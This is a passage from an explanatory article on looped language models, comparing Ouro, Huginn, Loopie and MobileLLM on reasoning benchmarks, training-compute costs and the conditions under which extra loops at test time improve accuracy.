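The gains extended to questions in English, though Jin and colleagues had to train a new adapter for each format. With an adapter trained on questions of one to four steps about fictional facts, Ouro answered eight-step questions with 91% to 92% accuracy after six or eight loops. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require combining several paragraphs, an adapter raised Ouro's exact match from 48.3% to 60.0% after four loops. The adapter improved MuSiQue results from two loops to eight, so this is weaker evidence that extra loops help than the results on programs, where reach grew steadily with more loops.

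### The cost of looping in training

The main objection to looped language models is that they take so much computation to train. Running a model N times for each token multiplies the computation by about N. The same amount of computation could train an ordinary model with about N times as many parameters, which Gao and colleagues say usually performs better. They argue that researchers should compare Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter version, which has four loops, with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. By the same calculation, Huginn should be compared with a model of 112 billion parameters.

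The figure for Huginn is too high, because Huginn loops only part of its stack. It has eight distinct layers and repeats four of them, so 32 loops execute 132 layers, or 16.5 times the number of distinct layers. Truncating the gradients further reduces the compute needed for training. The objection still holds for both models, but it doesn't apply to the comparison by Saunshi and colleagues, whose looped and ordinary models executed the same number of layers for the same number of tokens.

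Gao and colleagues responded to the objection with Loopie, a series of mixture-of-experts models that run each layer twice. They started from an ordinary design similar to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. They then converted it in three steps:

1. They halved the number of stored layers from 48 to 24 and ran each one twice, which left the nominal amount of computation unchanged.
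2. With half as many stored layers, training needed about half as much memory for intermediate results. They used the space to process twice as many examples at once on each processor, which made the hardware more efficient.
3. They spent the time saved on a larger model, with 27 layers instead of 24 and vectors of 2,304 numbers instead of 2,048.

The result, Loopie-20B-A2B, has 20 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion per token. Gao and colleagues chose its size so that one training update took about as long as one for the ordinary model on the same hardware. Both models trained on 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind at first, overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens, and stayed ahead on the average of eight benchmarks. The looped model also did better in four smaller pairs matched in the same way.

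This comparison matches training time, not arithmetic. The main part of a layer's computation grows with the square of the vector length, so the ratio of Loopie's nominal work to the ordinary model's is

(27 × 2 × 2304²) / (48 × 2048²) ≈ 1.42

Loopie therefore performs about 42% more nominal computation but makes up for it by using the processors more efficiently. Training time is a reasonable measure for someone paying for hardware by the hour. But the result depends on the memory limits and software that made the larger batches worthwhile, and it doesn't show that looping is better for the same amount of arithmetic. Gao and colleagues report consistent efficiency gains on several kinds of processor, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one machine. Comparing the ordinary model with the 24-layer version from the first step would test the effect of looping at equal nominal computation.

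Loopie's results also don't divide clearly into reasoning and memorizing. Its eight benchmarks include tests of general knowledge, scientific knowledge and common sense, and none consists mainly of math word problems. Its higher average might come from the extra computation as much as from any special advantage in reasoning.

Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because the benefit of each additional loop declined quickly in a small model trained on 250 billion tokens. They claim only that the computation would be better used elsewhere in large-scale training, not that more loops are useless. Loopie's result therefore supports sharing weights in training, but it doesn't show whether running more loops helps on harder problems.

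Gong and colleagues propose another way to reduce computation. Their ordinary and looped models learned the easy patterns equally well, so the researchers train without looping at first and switch to looping when progress slows. They report that this method uses less computation than looping throughout training and achieves comparable reasoning performance.

Looping can also add little to a model's running time if moving parameters takes longer than arithmetic. Le and colleagues cite MobileLLM, a language model with 125 million parameters and 30 layers. Running each layer twice raised its average score on commonsense tests from 46.3% to 47.0% and its running time on an iPhone 13 only from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds. A model with 60 distinct layers took 29.0 milliseconds.

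### What predicts a gain

Extra loops at test time are most likely to help under these conditions:

- **Harder problems need more repetitions of the same step.** Longer strings and longer chains have this property. A larger or more difficult input doesn't necessarily have it, as the chess results suggest.
- **The step looks the same on a longer input.** A running parity depends on one neighbour and one new bit, which is why a narrow attention window suits it. Addition would need a different arrangement, since matching digits start far apart.
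- **Training has made the model use its loops for that step.** Ouro needed only a small adapter to follow long programs, but without it, the extra loops did almost nothing.
- **The state stays usable beyond the training loop count.** Otherwise the model may lose its answer before the additional steps are complete.

Weight sharing can help even when the loop count never changes. The strongest case is a task that requires the same knowledge at different steps, as in the two-step questions on held-out facts. Weight sharing is also useful when storage is more limited than computation, because a looped model can match a larger model's accuracy with fewer parameters.

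Looping is a poor choice when the main difficulty is recalling facts and there is room for more parameters. Extra loops are unlikely to help if accuracy has already levelled off within the training range, as Huginn's nearly had on HellaSwag by 16 loops. A high score at the usual loop count predicts little about accuracy on longer problems.

For a new task, the most informative experiment varies problem difficulty and loop count together. If harder problems reach their best accuracy at higher loop counts, the model is probably using the extra loops for computation those problems require. If accuracy peaks at the same loop count for every difficulty level, more loops are unlikely to extend what the model can solve. The experiment should also include an ordinary model with the same effective depth and training data, to show whether sharing the weights helped.
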